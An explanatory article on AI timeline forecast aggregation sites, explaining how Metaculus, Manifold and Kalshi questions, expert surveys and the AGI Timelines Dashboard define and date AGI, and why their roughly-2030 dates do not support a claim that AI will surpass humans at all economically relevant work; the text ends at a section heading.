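# Forecast aggregation sites and the claim that AI will surpass humans at all economically relevant work around 2030

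## What AI timeline forecasts are and which sites collect them

An AI timeline forecast is an estimate of when artificial intelligence (AI) will reach a stated level of ability. Some forecasters give a probability for each future year, and others give a single date. These forecasts are most often about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a term for broadly human-level AI that each forecaster defines differently. Several websites, known as forecast aggregation sites, collect these forecasts and show them side by side or combine them into a single year. In 2026, that year has usually been around 2030.

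People who repeat the result can easily turn it into the larger claim that forecasts on aggregation sites show AI surpassing humans at all economically relevant tasks around 2030. The closest statement on such a site appears in *AGI/Singularity*, a page from the firm AIMultiple last revised on 9 November 2026. Its analyst Cem Dilmegani defines AGI as AI that matches human cognitive abilities across all tasks, and places its arrival between the late 2020s and the early 2030s. Even that definition requires AI only to match people, and only in cognitive abilities, while a great deal of paid work is physical. The best-known site, the AGI Timelines Dashboard, is further from the claim. It draws on questions about Turing tests, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person in conversation, and about bundles of benchmarks. None of those questions covers all economically relevant work.

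The dates matter because people plan around them. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, lists government officials setting national policy, investors allocating capital and laboratory leaders planning research. (Language models drafted most of the review's text; the four researchers directed and checked it.) The researchers advise these readers to build scenarios from the forecasts rather than plan for one date, and to decide in advance which observable events would make them revise a plan, such as AI automating more than half of AI research. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's approach to AI safety, surveys published forecasts and concludes that they support a wide range of dates. Its main example of support for an early date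 is an 80% probability, on the forecasting site Metaculus, that an AI would pass one version of the Turing test in 2029.

Other groups use the forecasts to advise the public. The careers advice group 80,000 Hours reviewed them for people deciding what to work on. Its review, *Shrinking AGI timelines*, concludes that AGI before 2030 is within the range of expert opinion, though none of the forecasts seems especially reliable. *Timelines to AGI*, a list kept by the campaign group PauseAI, acknowledges that past expert predictions were too optimistic but still urges readers to act as if AGI could arrive in the next few months. That advice depends on whether the chance of a very early date is large enough to worry about, much more than on whether the middle estimate is 2030 or 2045. A forecast given as a single year doesn't show that chance.

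### How to read a forecast

A forecast date such as 2031 usually comes from a cumulative probability curve, which gives the chance that the event will have happened by the end of each year. The curve can rise or stay level but never fall, since anything that has happened by 2030 has also happened by 2035. Here is an invented example.

| By the end of | Chance that the event has happened |
|---|---|
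| 2027 | 10% |
| 2029 | 30% |
| 2031 | 50% |
| 2035 | 68% |
| 2040 | 80% |
| 2048 | 90% |
| 2100 | 95% |

The median is the year when the cumulative probability curve reaches 50%, here 2031. The 80% interval runs from the year the curve reaches 10% to the year it reaches 90%, here 2027 to 2048.

Someone with this curve gives the event a 50% chance of happening by the end of 2031, which is not a prediction that it will happen in that year. Subtracting one row from the next gives the chance that it happens in the years between them, and for 2030 and 2031 together that is only 20%. The half of the probability that lies after 2031 includes 5% for the event happening after 2100 or never. Under this forecast, reaching the end of 2031 without the event would be no more surprising than a coin landing tails.

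The median also moves later as time passes without the event. Suppose 2031 ends without it and the forecaster learns nothing else. Only the later half of the curve is left, and its midpoint is where the original curve crosses 75%, at about 2038. The median has moved seven years later, though the forecaster has not changed their mind about anything. If a site's date slips a little each year, the passage of time may therefore be the only cause. A site whose date stays the same has, in effect, become more optimistic about how soon the event will happen.

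Real curves tend to be lopsided in the same way. On 23 May 2026 the AGI Timelines Dashboard had a median of 2031 and an 80% interval from 2027 to 2043, which extends four years before the median and twelve years after it. Samotsvety, a forecasting team with a strong competition record, had a much longer tail. Dilmegani reports that in January 2026 eight of its members jointly gave AGI a 10% chance by the end of that year, 50% by 2041 and 90% by 2164. The 2041 median alone doesn't show that these forecasters thought AGI was possible within the year, or that they left a 10% chance that it would come after 2164 or never.

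### Where the forecasts come from

Metaculus is a forecasting platform where people enter probabilities rather than place bets, and it scores their accuracy once the answer is known. According to 80,000 Hours, one of its AGI questions has drawn nearly 2,000 forecasts, which in February 2026 put the chance of AGI at 25% by 2029 and 50% by 2033.

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, and the price of a contract serves as the event's probability. Kalshi and Polymarket use real money, while Manifold mainly uses play money. In August 2026, Kalshi traders put a 45% chance on OpenAI achieving AGI by 2030. That contract gives a probability for only one company and one date. Dudley and Magdaleno (2026), in *Prediction Markets Underperform Simple Baselines For Infectious Disease Forecasting*, note that prediction markets have often rivalled or beaten expert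 forecasters and pollsters on elections and finance. But the markets did worse than simple baselines on infectious disease, where traders typically have no training in epidemiology, so a good record on elections is weak evidence that they can forecast AI well.

An expert survey asks a chosen group the same questions over a short period. In the 2023 round of the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 published AI researchers. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance that by 2047 unaided machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, which the survey calls high-level machine intelligence. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) repeats its survey at intervals. Its eighth wave, in April and May 2026, included 205 experts, 52 superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts) and 601 members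 of the public.

The median expert's date for AGI in that wave was 2050. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* explains that panelists first gave the probability that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and then the year in which they would expect this if it happens. The 2050 date comes from the second answer, which assumes that it does happen. Someone who gives AGI a 70% chance this century gives it only a 35% chance of arriving by their median year in the second answer. The survey date therefore looks earlier than it should next to a Metaculus median, which makes no such assumption.

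Some people publish forecasts under their own names, including heads of AI companies and people who forecast for a living. 80,000 Hours' *Will we have AGI by 2030?* quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as saying in January 2026 that if the exponential trend continues, it can only be a few years before AI is "better than humans at essentially everything". This is closer to the claim about all economically relevant work than anything on the platforms, but Amodei raises money on the prospect. Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, who are professional forecasters, plan to revise their forecasts every quarter. Early in 2026, Kokotajlo moved his median date for an "Automated Coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. This milestone covers only software work and is roughly the point at which an AI company would sooner lay off all its human software engineers than stop using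 AI for coding.

### The main aggregation sites

Goodheart Labs runs the AGI Timelines Dashboard, which combines forecasts from Metaculus, Manifold and Kalshi into one curve with a median and an 80% interval. It leaves out surveys of researchers and the views of named individuals. Its date therefore reflects the views of people who choose to forecast or trade on those three sites, and it applies to the events defined in the sites' questions.

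FutureSearch, a company that sells AI tools for research and forecasting, tracks individual forecasters instead. Its *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) charts median forecasts from thirteen people, the Metaculus community and the company itself at four points from about 2023 to April 2026, but does not combine them into one date. Because the same names recur, readers can see when a person changes their mind, which an average can hide. The chart includes only forecasters who had published at least two precise forecasts with confidence intervals. Most famous people in AI have never done so, and those who have are likely to be unusually absorbed in the question.

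The FutureSearch chart shows forecasts of when machines could do most purely cognitive labour better, faster and more cheaply than people. The chart's author admits that attributing this definition to some of the forecasters is a bit of a stretch. The definition is narrower than "all economically relevant work" because it excludes physical work and requires only most cognitive work.

An older collection shows how much the choice of sources can matter. In 2023 the research group Epoch AI published a literature review of ten forecasts, five from explicit models and five from human judgement. Its staff weighted each forecast by how much they trusted it. Among the models, they gave the most weight, 0.50, to Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors", which uses brains and evolution as guides to estimate how much computation it would take to train a human-level system, and works out when someone could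 afford it. Its median was 2052. The next, at 0.28, was Tom Davidson's "semi-informative priors", which treats the history of AI research as a run of failed attempts and estimates the chance that the next one will succeed. Its cumulative probability of success was still below 50% in 2100.

The models had a weighted median of 2089. The judgement-based forecasts, in which Samotsvety and Metaculus carried the most weight, had a median of 2045. The same staff produced both dates, which are 44 years apart. Epoch AI warned that the results were sensitive to the weights and even more so to the method of combining the forecasts. It also cautioned that the review's ten sources defined the event in slightly different ways. The review is out of date as a guide to current opinion because its Metaculus figure, a median of 2039 from 314 forecasters, dates from October 2022, before the release of ChatGPT.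 It is still a useful example because anyone can see and dispute the weights.

AIMultiple has the largest count of predictions and the least clear link between its sources and its headline. It is a commercial firm whose site advertises premium access and services. Dilmegani reaches "10,000 predictions" by adding up more than 6,000 participants in 11 surveys, about 3,900 predictions from Metaculus, Manifold and Kalshi, and the statements of 18 individuals. The oldest survey had 21 respondents, at a conference in 2009. Survey participants make up about 60% of the total, yet most of the surveys give a 50% chance of AGI between 2047 and 2061. The headline range of late 2020s to early 2030s fits the entrepreneurs' predictions and most of the Metaculus questions much better than it fits the surveys.

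According to the same page, most AI experts consider AGI inevitable, although 21% of respondents in a 2019 survey it covers answered that AGI would never come. Dilmegani's summary of an August 2025 MIT report gives a date of around 2047 for machines surpassing people at all economically valuable tasks. This site comes nearest to making the claim about 2030, but the forecast on it that matches the claim's wording is about 17 years later.

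Press reports tend to drop such details. Live Science's *AGI could now arrive as early as 2026*, published when the count was about 8,600, put the earliest date in its headline and described AGI as a system with "superhuman intelligence". Dilmegani's current page requires only that the AI match people.

The four collections also share much of their material, and all of them include Metaculus. Cotra appears on the FutureSearch chart, on AIMultiple's list and twice in the Epoch AI review, once for the model and once for a personal forecast. Samotsvety is in both the Epoch AI review and the AIMultiple count, and Lifland, who was one of its leaders, has his own line on the FutureSearch chart. The chief executive of FutureSearch was previously chief technology officer of Metaculus, and many FutureSearch staff also worked at Metaculus. When two of these sites show similar dates, it is partly because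 they include some of the same people's forecasts.

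## Checking which event each forecast is about

Similar dates on two sites may be for different events, so a reader needs to check the resolution criteria, the written conditions that decide whether and when a forecast event counts as having happened. Metaculus scores its forecasters by those conditions, and Manifold and Kalshi pay out by them, so a careful forecaster follows them even where they differ from the title. In April 2026 the AGI Timelines Dashboard listed three Metaculus questions, one Manifold market and one Kalshi market as its inputs. Their titles include phrases such as "general AI" and "AGI", but their conditions involve exams, programming exercises, a video game, a model car and conversations with judges.

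### The three Metaculus questions

The Metaculus question on "weakly general AI" has the lowest bar of the five. It requires a single system to pass a Turing test of the standard that would have won the silver Loebner Prize, an award in a long-running chatbot contest. The same system must handle Winograd schemas, sentences with an ambiguous pronoun that readers interpret by common sense. In "the trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", for example, "it" has to be the trophy. The system must also score at the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American university admissions test, working only from images of the pages. It must learn the 1984 Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and the normal controls, and explore all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play.

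A system could meet all four of the Metaculus question's conditions without being able to do anyone's job. By February 2026 the business professor Ethan Mollick thought that only the Atari game remained. Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026) reports that he credited GPT-3 with the Winograd schemas, GPT-4 with the SAT and GPT-4.5 with the Turing test. The Turing test is the most debatable of these. Metaculus administrators had pointed out that judges in past Loebner contests put Winograd schemas to the chatbots, so a few minutes of small talk would probably not count. The question also requires a single system, and Mollick's list uses three models, though newer models can presumably do whatever GPT-3 and GPT-4 did. The question was still open on 20 March 2026, when Longterm Wiki, an online reference site about AI, saved a copy of the Metaculus page.

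Barnett (2020), in *When will the first general AI system be devised*, set a higher bar for "general AI". Matthew Barnett's question also requires one system to meet four conditions, all of which at least some humans can meet. The system must:

- reliably pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, in which people can send text, images and audio and the judges ask difficult questions designed to expose the machine;
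- given suitable robot hardware and instructions that a person could read, satisfactorily assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4, or something equivalent;
- average at least 90% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects that Dan Hendrycks and colleagues put together;
- solve at least 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS, a collection of programming exercises, with only one answer allowed for each.

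A single demonstration is enough for the Turing test and for the model car. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a play-money market that copies the question, gives an older version of the full text, including the rules for settling it. The system has to be "unified", which rules out a bundle of specialised programs. It must be able, for example, to explain its reasoning on an exam answer or report its progress while building the car. The question resolves at the first of three events: a direct demonstration of all four abilities, a "confident credible statement" from the developers that an existing system has them, or a majority vote by Barnett and two AI experts chosen by Barnett. A company could therefore settle the question with a sufficiently convincing announcement, without demonstrating the system to outsiders.

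Metaculus has loosened one condition, which previously also required the system to score at least 75% in every MMLU subject. Ånestrand (2025) quoted that requirement in *Forecasting AGI* in February 2025, but it is missing from the 15 March 2026 copy in Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question*. A system could now score 50% in five of the 57 subjects if it averaged about 94% in the others. This probably changed few forecasts. GPT-4o already averaged 88.7% when Ånestrand wrote the post, which lists robotics and programming as the conditions furthest from being met. AI has since become far better at programming, which leaves the model car as the most likely obstacle. The question was still open after 10 November 2026, because Metaculus listed a forecast published that day among the factors that might change the expected date.

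Metaculus' *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022) drops the robot and the exams and tests only conversation. Barnett wrote this question too, and recommended it as a clearer and more thorough definition of AGI than an earlier one. "Long" means at least two hours. "Informed" means that the judges and the people they compare with the machine all have an expert understanding of AI and how it fails. "Adversarial" means that everyone involved makes a real effort to expose the machine.

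The test is easier to pass than this setting suggests, because it requires only that at least half the judges rate the AI as more human than at least a fifth of the human participants. With five human participants, a judge who ranks the AI fifth out of six counts in its favour. Someone must publish a credible account of the test, and Metaculus administrators then decide whether the test was well designed and free of cheating. In October 2025 the question was open and had 175 forecasters, about a tenth as many as the question on "general AI".

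### The two markets on a Turing test

Manifold's *AGI When?* resolves to the year in which an AI exists that is capable of passing a high-quality adversarial Turing test, even if no test takes place. For details, the market's text refers traders to either Barnett's question on the long Turing test or a bet between the futurist Ray Kurzweil and the entrepreneur Mitch Kapor. The criteria are still marked as a draft. The market was open in May 2026. Its last answer, 2049, also covers every later year.

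Traders in the comments disagree about how good a test has to be. One cites an experiment in which participants judged GPT-4.5, instructed to act human, to be the real person 73% of the time. Others reply that the conversations lasted only five minutes and that the participants must not have been very perceptive, since they did worse than random guessing. Someone who buys shares in a particular year is betting partly on the technology and partly on how Manifold will eventually interpret its draft.

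The bet between Kurzweil and Kapor has much more precise terms. Under the rules in Kurzweil (2002), *A wager on the Turing test*, a committee with one member for each bettor and a neutral third member picks three judges and three human "foils". Each judge interviews the computer and the three foils by text message for two hours apiece, or 24 hours in all. The computer must convince at least two judges that it is human. The judges also rank the four candidates from least to most human, and the computer's median rank must be at least as high as that of two of the foils. Kurzweil wins if a computer meets both conditions before the end of 2029.

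These rules and Barnett's can give different results for the same test. Suppose all three judges rank the same person last and the computer just above that person. The computer has then beaten one of the three humans, which is more than a fifth, so it meets Barnett's pass mark. It fails under the bet's rules because it has matched only one human and needs to match two. Barnett also requires the judges to be experts in AI, while the bet lets the committee choose them. Manifold's market refers to both sets of rules, so its traders can't tell which would apply.

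Kalshi has a contract on the bet. Kalshi's *CFTC Regulation 40.2(a) Notification* (2024), a filing with the American commodities regulator, sets a payout of one dollar if the Long Bets Foundation records a win for Kurzweil and nothing otherwise. Trading ends when the bet is settled, or on 31 December 2030 at the latest. These terms match the dashboard's Kalshi input, a market on AI passing the Turing test before 2030. The price gives the chance of a pass by the bet's deadline, but doesn't indicate when AI might pass if Kurzweil loses.

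A formal test also takes money and organisation. Under the rules, anyone who calls for a session before the final one in 2029 normally has to find the funds, and the foundation running the bet need not hold more than two of these early sessions. An AI that could pass in 2026 might therefore have no recorded pass until 2029. Manifold traders also argue that companies train their systems to be honest and may never build one that is good at pretending to be a person. One trader thinks Kurzweil should therefore lose by the letter of the rules, while others expect one of the bettors to concede without any test. If Kapor conceded, Kalshi's contract would presumably pay out, because it depends only on who wins.

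### The definitions that concern work

None of the dashboard's five inputs has a condition about jobs, wages or costs. Readers who want forecasts about those have to turn to the surveys and to people who forecast under their own names.

ESPAI, the survey of published AI researchers, defines two events. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) requires unaided machines to beat human workers on quality and cost at every task. Full automation of labor (FAOL) requires that, for every occupation, machines could be built to do it better and more cheaply than human workers. Both cover physical work, from roofing to surgery. AI Impacts instructed respondents to think about feasibility rather than adoption, and to ignore cases where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury. The respondents put FAOL decades later than HLMI, even though an occupation consists of tasks, and a machine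 that beats people at every task ought to beat them at every occupation as well.

Other writers use these labels differently. Sarma and colleagues say FAOL requires economic deployment as well as ability, although the survey's wording doesn't require deployment. They also use an older definition of HLMI, from a survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom: machines that could do most people's jobs at least as well as an ordinary person. This definition covers most jobs rather than every task, requires machines only to match an ordinary person, and has no cost condition. So two forecasts for "HLMI" can be about quite different events.

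For its LEAP survey, the Forecasting Research Institute defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. Running it must also cost no more than five times as much as equivalent human labour. The system is compared with professionals' performance in 2025, so the threshold doesn't rise if people improve by working with AI.

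LEAP's cost condition is much looser than ESPAI's. If an accountant's work costs $60 an hour, a system that does the same work for $300 qualifies under LEAP's definition, although few firms would replace the accountant with it. Under ESPAI's definition of HLMI, the system would have to cost less than $60. The event LEAP's panelists dated also has a built-in delay, since it happens only when more than half the panel agree that such a system exists. A footnote in the institute's article describes the system differently, as a commercial system that does better than the best people at nearly all non-physical tasks. Beating the best person at a task is much harder than beating the 90th percentile, so anyone who quotes the survey's date should say which wording they mean.

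FutureSearch's definition is the easiest to meet of those concerned with work. It covers most purely cognitive labour, so people could still do a large minority of office work, and it excludes jobs such as nursing that mix thought with physical care.

The AI Futures Project's milestone is Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), which Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) define in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* as AI that is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks. They also describe it there as AI that can automate all white-collar work, which is a lower standard, since most white-collar work doesn't need a top expert. Sarma and colleagues limit the term to cognitive tasks, including adapting to new situations and learning new skills. They add that such systems could automate almost all remote work "given adequate resources", so a very expensive system would apparently qualify.

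The table sets all ten beside the claim that AI will surpass humans at all economically relevant tasks.

| Question or definition | Physical work? | Share of tasks | Human level to beat | Cost condition | Ability or actual use | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, "weakly general AI" | No | Four set tests | 75th-percentile student in mathematics; convincing in conversation | None | Ability | Metaculus |
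| Metaculus, "general AI" | One model car | Four set tests | Convincing in conversation; 90% on two benchmarks | None | Ability | A demonstration, the developers or a committee of three |
| Metaculus, long Turing test | No | Conversation only | More human than a fifth of participants, for half the judges | None | Ability, in a published test | Metaculus administrators |
| Manifold, "AGI When?" | No | Conversation only | Judges can't reliably spot the machine | None | Ability, with no test needed | Manifold |
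| Kalshi, Turing test before 2030 | No | Conversation only | Convinces two of three judges; ranks level with two of three people | None | Ability, in an official test | Long Bets Foundation |
| HLMI (ESPAI) | Yes | Every task | Human workers | Cheaper than people | Ability | Nobody; each respondent interprets it |
| FAOL (ESPAI) | Yes | Every occupation | Human workers | Cheaper than people | Ability | Nobody; each respondent interprets it |
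| AGI (LEAP) | No | 90% of useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation | 90th-percentile professional in 2025 | At most five times human cost | Ability, in a product on sale | Majority of the panel |
| FutureSearch's chart | No | Most purely cognitive labour | People in general | Cheaper than people | Ability | Nobody; the chart's author matches forecasts to it |
| TED-AI | No | Virtually all cognitive tasks | Top experts | None stated | Ability | The forecasters themselves |
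| "All economically relevant tasks" | Yes | All | Not stated | Not stated | Ability | Nobody |

Every row is about ability. LEAP's definition comes closest to use because it requires the system to be on sale, though it doesn't require anyone to buy it. Sarma and colleagues separate three stages that people often confuse: a capability exists, perhaps only inside the company that built it; organisations use it widely; and productivity, employment or security measurably change. After American factories adopted electricity, productivity gains across whole sectors took two to four decades to appear. AI may spread much faster, since companies can deliver it over the internet, and ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months. Either way, a researcher who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on employment until 2045 could both be right.

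### Two hard cases

An AI could meet the criteria for every question on the dashboard and still be unable to run a project lasting several months. It could pass as human in a two-hour conversation with expert judges, assemble the model Ferrari, do well in the exams, write short programs and explore all 24 rooms of *Montezuma's Revenge*. But if a hospital put it in charge of a nine-month move to a new records system, it might lose track of what the nurses asked for by the third month and keep going back to a fix that failed in the first week.

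All five inputs would count this system as a success if it passed the official Turing test by Kalshi's deadline. Apart from the model car and the Atari game, nothing on the list has to take longer than two hours, and no condition involves a goal that changes during the task. Ånestrand warns that a system could meet all of Metaculus's conditions for "general AI" and still not act independently enough to replace human workers. Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* raises a similar concern, that a rigid model unable to develop new abilities for itself might qualify. In April 2026 the market price implied a 76% chance that the question's creator would not feel comfortable calling the winning system AGI, but only seven people had traded, so the price is weak evidence.

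Most of the definitions about work exclude the hospital's AI. HLMI and FAOL exclude it because managing long projects is both a task and an occupation, and TED-AI excludes it because top experts manage such projects well. LEAP's definition is less clear, because the result depends on what counts as one task. If a panelist treats the records system as a single task, the AI fails at the main thing a project manager does. If the panelist divides it into a thousand emails, schedules and budget checks, the AI might beat a very good manager on more than 90% of them and still leave the hospital without working records. FutureSearch's definition might include the AI, since most cognitive labour could consist of shorter pieces of work.

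Suppose an AI does all office work better and more cheaply than the best people, including the nine-month project, but cannot usefully control a robot. It meets LEAP's definition, FutureSearch's definition and TED-AI. It does not meet HLMI, FAOL or "all economically relevant tasks", because people still do the cooking, plumbing and nursing. Metaculus's "general AI" question would also stay open, because it requires a system that can assemble a model car. That could happen long after AI can do all office work.

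The same AI might not settle the Turing test questions either. It could be good at law without being good at passing for a human, and judges might recognise it by its speed or its refusal to lie about having a childhood. Manifold's market would depend on whether the system could pretend to be human, and Kalshi's on whether somebody organised the test or Kapor conceded.

The robotics condition can also be too easy to be a good measure of physical work. The robot has to assemble the model Ferrari satisfactorily only once, and it doesn't have to be faster, cheaper or better than a hobbyist. A robot that can do this on a clean, well-lit table could still be useless on a building site.

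### Which way each question pulls the combined year

An AI that surpassed people at all economically relevant tasks could do nearly everything the dashboard's five inputs require, because people are already paid to write programs, assemble things, answer technical questions and hold conversations. If one event can't happen without another, the prerequisite is at least as likely to have happened by any given year, so its median year can't be later. For example, someone who gives AI a 50% chance of surpassing people at all paid work by 2045 has to give each prerequisite at least a 50% chance by then. The dashboard's year is therefore best read as an early limit on the same forecasters' median year for all economically relevant work, which could be much later.

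Sarma and colleagues expect the same bias on forecasting platforms in general, because a platform needs conditions that somebody can check, and such conditions set a narrower target that AI will reach sooner. Ånestrand describes another Manifold question that defines AGI more broadly, as AI that can in theory perform any intellectual task a human can, and finds it closer to what AGI really means. But with a definition that broad, traders must also guess how somebody else will judge a borderline system.

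The limit isn't strict, because a few conditions are hard for reasons that have little to do with work. An AI could be an excellent engineer and still exceed the 100-hour limit on practice at *Montezuma's Revenge*. The need to imitate a person affects all five inputs, and Kalshi's question also depends on an official test being held in time. These obstacles push the dates later, or lower Kalshi's price, without making the questions better measures of economic ability.

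Of the five inputs, "weakly general AI" pulls the combined year earliest, and three of its four conditions may already have been met. The Turing test questions come next. Their expert judges or formal rules make them harder than the "weak" question, but they don't test months-long work or physical skill either. "General AI" pulls the year latest. Metaculus forecasts in October 2025 followed this order, with August 2027 for "weakly general AI", May 2029 for the long Turing test and October 2033 for "general AI", about six years after the "weak" version. "General AI" is also the only input that includes physical work, so it is the only one through which slow progress in robotics can directly delay the dashboard's date.

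## How a forecasting platform or market produces a date

Metaculus asks each forecaster for a probability curve and combines the curves, while Manifold and Kalshi use trading prices. The results look alike on a dashboard, but they can differ from what participants believe for different reasons.

### From one person's curve to Metaculus's date

A forecaster answers a date question by using sliders to shape a probability curve over a range of dates. One slider sets the most likely date, and others set how far the probability spreads on either side. Metaculus also lets forecasters add several peaks with different weights, so someone who expects AGI either by 2030 or, if current methods stall, around 2060 can enter both possibilities. If the range has an open upper end, forecasters can put some probability beyond the last date.

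Metaculus displays the median and the two quartiles, which are the dates by which the curve reaches 25% and 75%. In February 2025, it showed a median of April 2030 for "general AI", with quartiles of October 2026 and April 2038 and a 1.7% chance of a date after 2199. The quartiles enclose only the middle half of the probability, so they make the forecast look more precise than an 80% interval from the same curve would.

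The combined forecast, which Metaculus calls the Community Prediction, takes four steps:

1. Metaculus keeps only the latest forecast from each person.
2. It numbers these forecasts from the oldest, 1, to the newest, *N*.
3. It gives forecast number *n* a weight proportional to e^√*n*, so newer forecasts count for more.
4. It combines the weighted forecasts.

Metaculus describes its combined forecast as a median weighted by recency. On a yes-or-no question, this is the probability with half the total weight on either side. On a date question, Metaculus uses the weights to combine the forecasts into one cumulative probability curve, and the headline date is where that curve reaches 50%.

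The weights heavily favour recent forecasts. About 1,800 people have answered the "general AI" question, and if all their forecasts still stand, the newest 57 or so carry half the total weight. Metaculus's rule of thumb is that roughly √*N* people must enter or update a forecast to change the result substantially, which means about 42 people for "general AI" and about 13 for the long Turing test question with its 175 forecasters. A few dozen people reacting to an impressive new model can therefore move the date on a question that about 1,800 people have answered.

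A forecast's weight depends on its place in the order of submission, not its age. If nobody submitted a forecast on a question for two years, the newest forecasts would keep their full weight. Forecasters who still hold the same view can "reaffirm" it, which enters the same forecast again with a new date.

Metaculus also withdraws forecasts that users don't update. By default it does this after 10% of the question's lifetime, with an email reminder beforehand, and users can change the percentage. On a question that lasts a year, 10% is about five weeks. But Barnett's question on "general AI" opened in August 2020 and doesn't close until December 2199, so 10% of its lifetime is about 18 years. A forecast entered in November 2026 could stand until late 2044 without an update.

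Suppose someone entered the community's February 2025 curve as their own forecast and never updated it. A quarter of their probability was on dates before 10 October 2026, which have now passed without the event. Removing that quarter and rescaling the rest would move their median from 2030 to the point where the old curve reaches 62.5%, somewhere between 2030 and 2038, but their forecast still has the old median. The recency weights give such forecasts little influence on a busy question but more on a quiet one.

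Each person also gets one forecast, however much they know. *Metaculus and medians* quotes a critic who was confident that the community was wrong about a cryptocurrency and objected that "you can't size your bets". A trader with the same confidence could have staked a large sum. The reply there is that a median protects the result from people who enter absurd numbers and would stake a lot on them. Until November 2024, Metaculus also published a second forecast that gave more weight to people with better records. On questions that resolved in 2021, it was only marginally more accurate than the Community Prediction.

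The 1,800 forecasts are also not independent. Metaculus hides the Community Prediction when a question opens so that the first few forecasts don't influence everyone else, but this usually lasts only two or three days. After that, anyone can copy it. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* acknowledges that always copying the Community Prediction would earn decent scores, because it is much better than most forecasters. Metaculus leaves bots out of the Community Prediction by default.

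### How Metaculus scores a question that is open until 2199

Metaculus bases its scores on the natural logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to what happened. This is a "proper" scoring rule, so forecasters get the best score on average by entering what they believe. Someone who thinks a yes-or-no event has an 80% chance can expect an average of +28 on Metaculus's scale if they enter 80%. Exaggerating to 90% lowers the average to +21, and entering 99% lowers it to −34, because the penalty for a confident mistake is so large.

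For a date question, the score depends on the height of the person's curve at the date the event happened. Someone who puts nearly all their probability on 2031 gets little credit if the event happens in 2034, and no less if it happens in 2090. Metaculus acknowledged in a document on its scoring choices that many users found this counterintuitive. This scoring method gives forecasters a good reason to enter wide curves when they are unsure.

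Metaculus reports two main versions of the score. The Baseline score compares a forecast with a flat curve that treats every outcome as equally likely. The Peer score compares it with everyone else's forecasts on the same question, and the participants' Peer scores add up to zero. Both are averages over time, so a forecast that stands for a year counts for twelve times as much as one that stands for a month. This rewards people for keeping their forecasts current. Metaculus accepts that it also penalises people with good judgement who forget to update.

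Metaculus averages a forecaster's scores over the whole period from a question's opening to its scheduled close, and counts every day after an early resolution as zero. This makes the reward tiny on very long questions that resolve early. If an AI met the "general AI" conditions in August 2033, the question would have been open for 13 of its scheduled 179 years, or about 7%. A forecaster who had averaged a very good Baseline score of +100 since the first day would receive about +7. Even a forecaster who had averaged the worst possible score, about −230, would lose only 17 points.

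Metaculus has a good reason for the zeros. The question "Will a new human land on the Moon before 2030?" can resolve early only if the answer is yes. Without the zeros, forecasters could improve their expected scores by entering nearly 100% at first, when only a "yes" could end the question, and lowering their forecasts later. Counting every scheduled day removes that advantage. On the AGI questions, forecasters still score best on average by entering what they believe, but the scores give them little reason to research the questions at length.

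Metaculus partly addresses this problem by grouping long-term questions in its rankings, so that people who forecast decades ahead compete with one another. It has also considered scoring the forecast each person holds when 10% of a question's life has passed, which would reward early judgement without requiring constant updates. For the "general AI" question, that point falls in 2038, five years after the question resolves in this example. People probably put effort into these questions more because they are interested in AI and want a good public record than because of the score.

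### How Manifold turns trades into a curve

A "yes" share on Manifold pays one unit of play money if the event happens, and a "no" share pays one if it doesn't. A trader who believes the chance is 50% can expect to profit by buying "yes" at 0.35, and the purchase pushes the price up.

On Manifold, anyone can buy shares from an automated market maker, a program that holds a pool of "yes" and "no" shares and sets their price by a formula, so a trade doesn't need a second person on the other side. In the simplest version in Manifold's *Maniswap*, a pool with *y* "yes" shares and *n* "no" shares gives a probability of *n*/(*y* + *n*), and every trade must leave *y* × *n* unchanged.

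The example there starts with 3 "yes" shares and 2 "no" shares, so the product is 6 and the probability of "yes" is 2/5, or 40%. A trader spends 1 unit on "yes". The program turns the money into one share of each kind and adds both to the pool, which now has 4 "yes" and 3 "no". To bring the product back to 6, it gives the trader 2 "yes" shares. That leaves 2 "yes" and 3 "no" in the pool, so the probability is now 60%.

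One unit moved that price by 20 percentage points because the pool was small. With 300 "yes" shares and 200 "no" shares, the same purchase would move it from 40% to about 40.2%. Manifold's *Market details* describes a later version of the formula that weights the two kinds of share differently, based on a starting probability that the market's creator chooses.

A market with one answer for each year gives a probability distribution over years. Suppose shares in the years 2027 through 2031 cost 0.08, 0.12, 0.13, 0.12 and 0.10. Each price is the chance that the event happens in that year. The prices add up to 45% by the end of 2030 and 55% by the end of 2031, so the median year is 2031.

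If a market's last answer is open-ended, it can hide the upper end of the forecast. Manifold's "AGI When?" market groups 2049 and all later years into one answer. If that answer were priced at 0.12, only 88% of the probability would fall before 2049. The upper end of the 80% interval, which is the 90th percentile, would then be in 2049 or later, but the market wouldn't show which year.

Manifold's copy of Barnett's question showed an "expected" year of about 2036 in April 2026. This is the average of the possible years, weighted by their probabilities. The long tail of late dates pulls the average later than the median, so Manifold's expected year can differ from Metaculus's median even when the underlying forecasts are the same.

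### What a Kalshi price tells a reader

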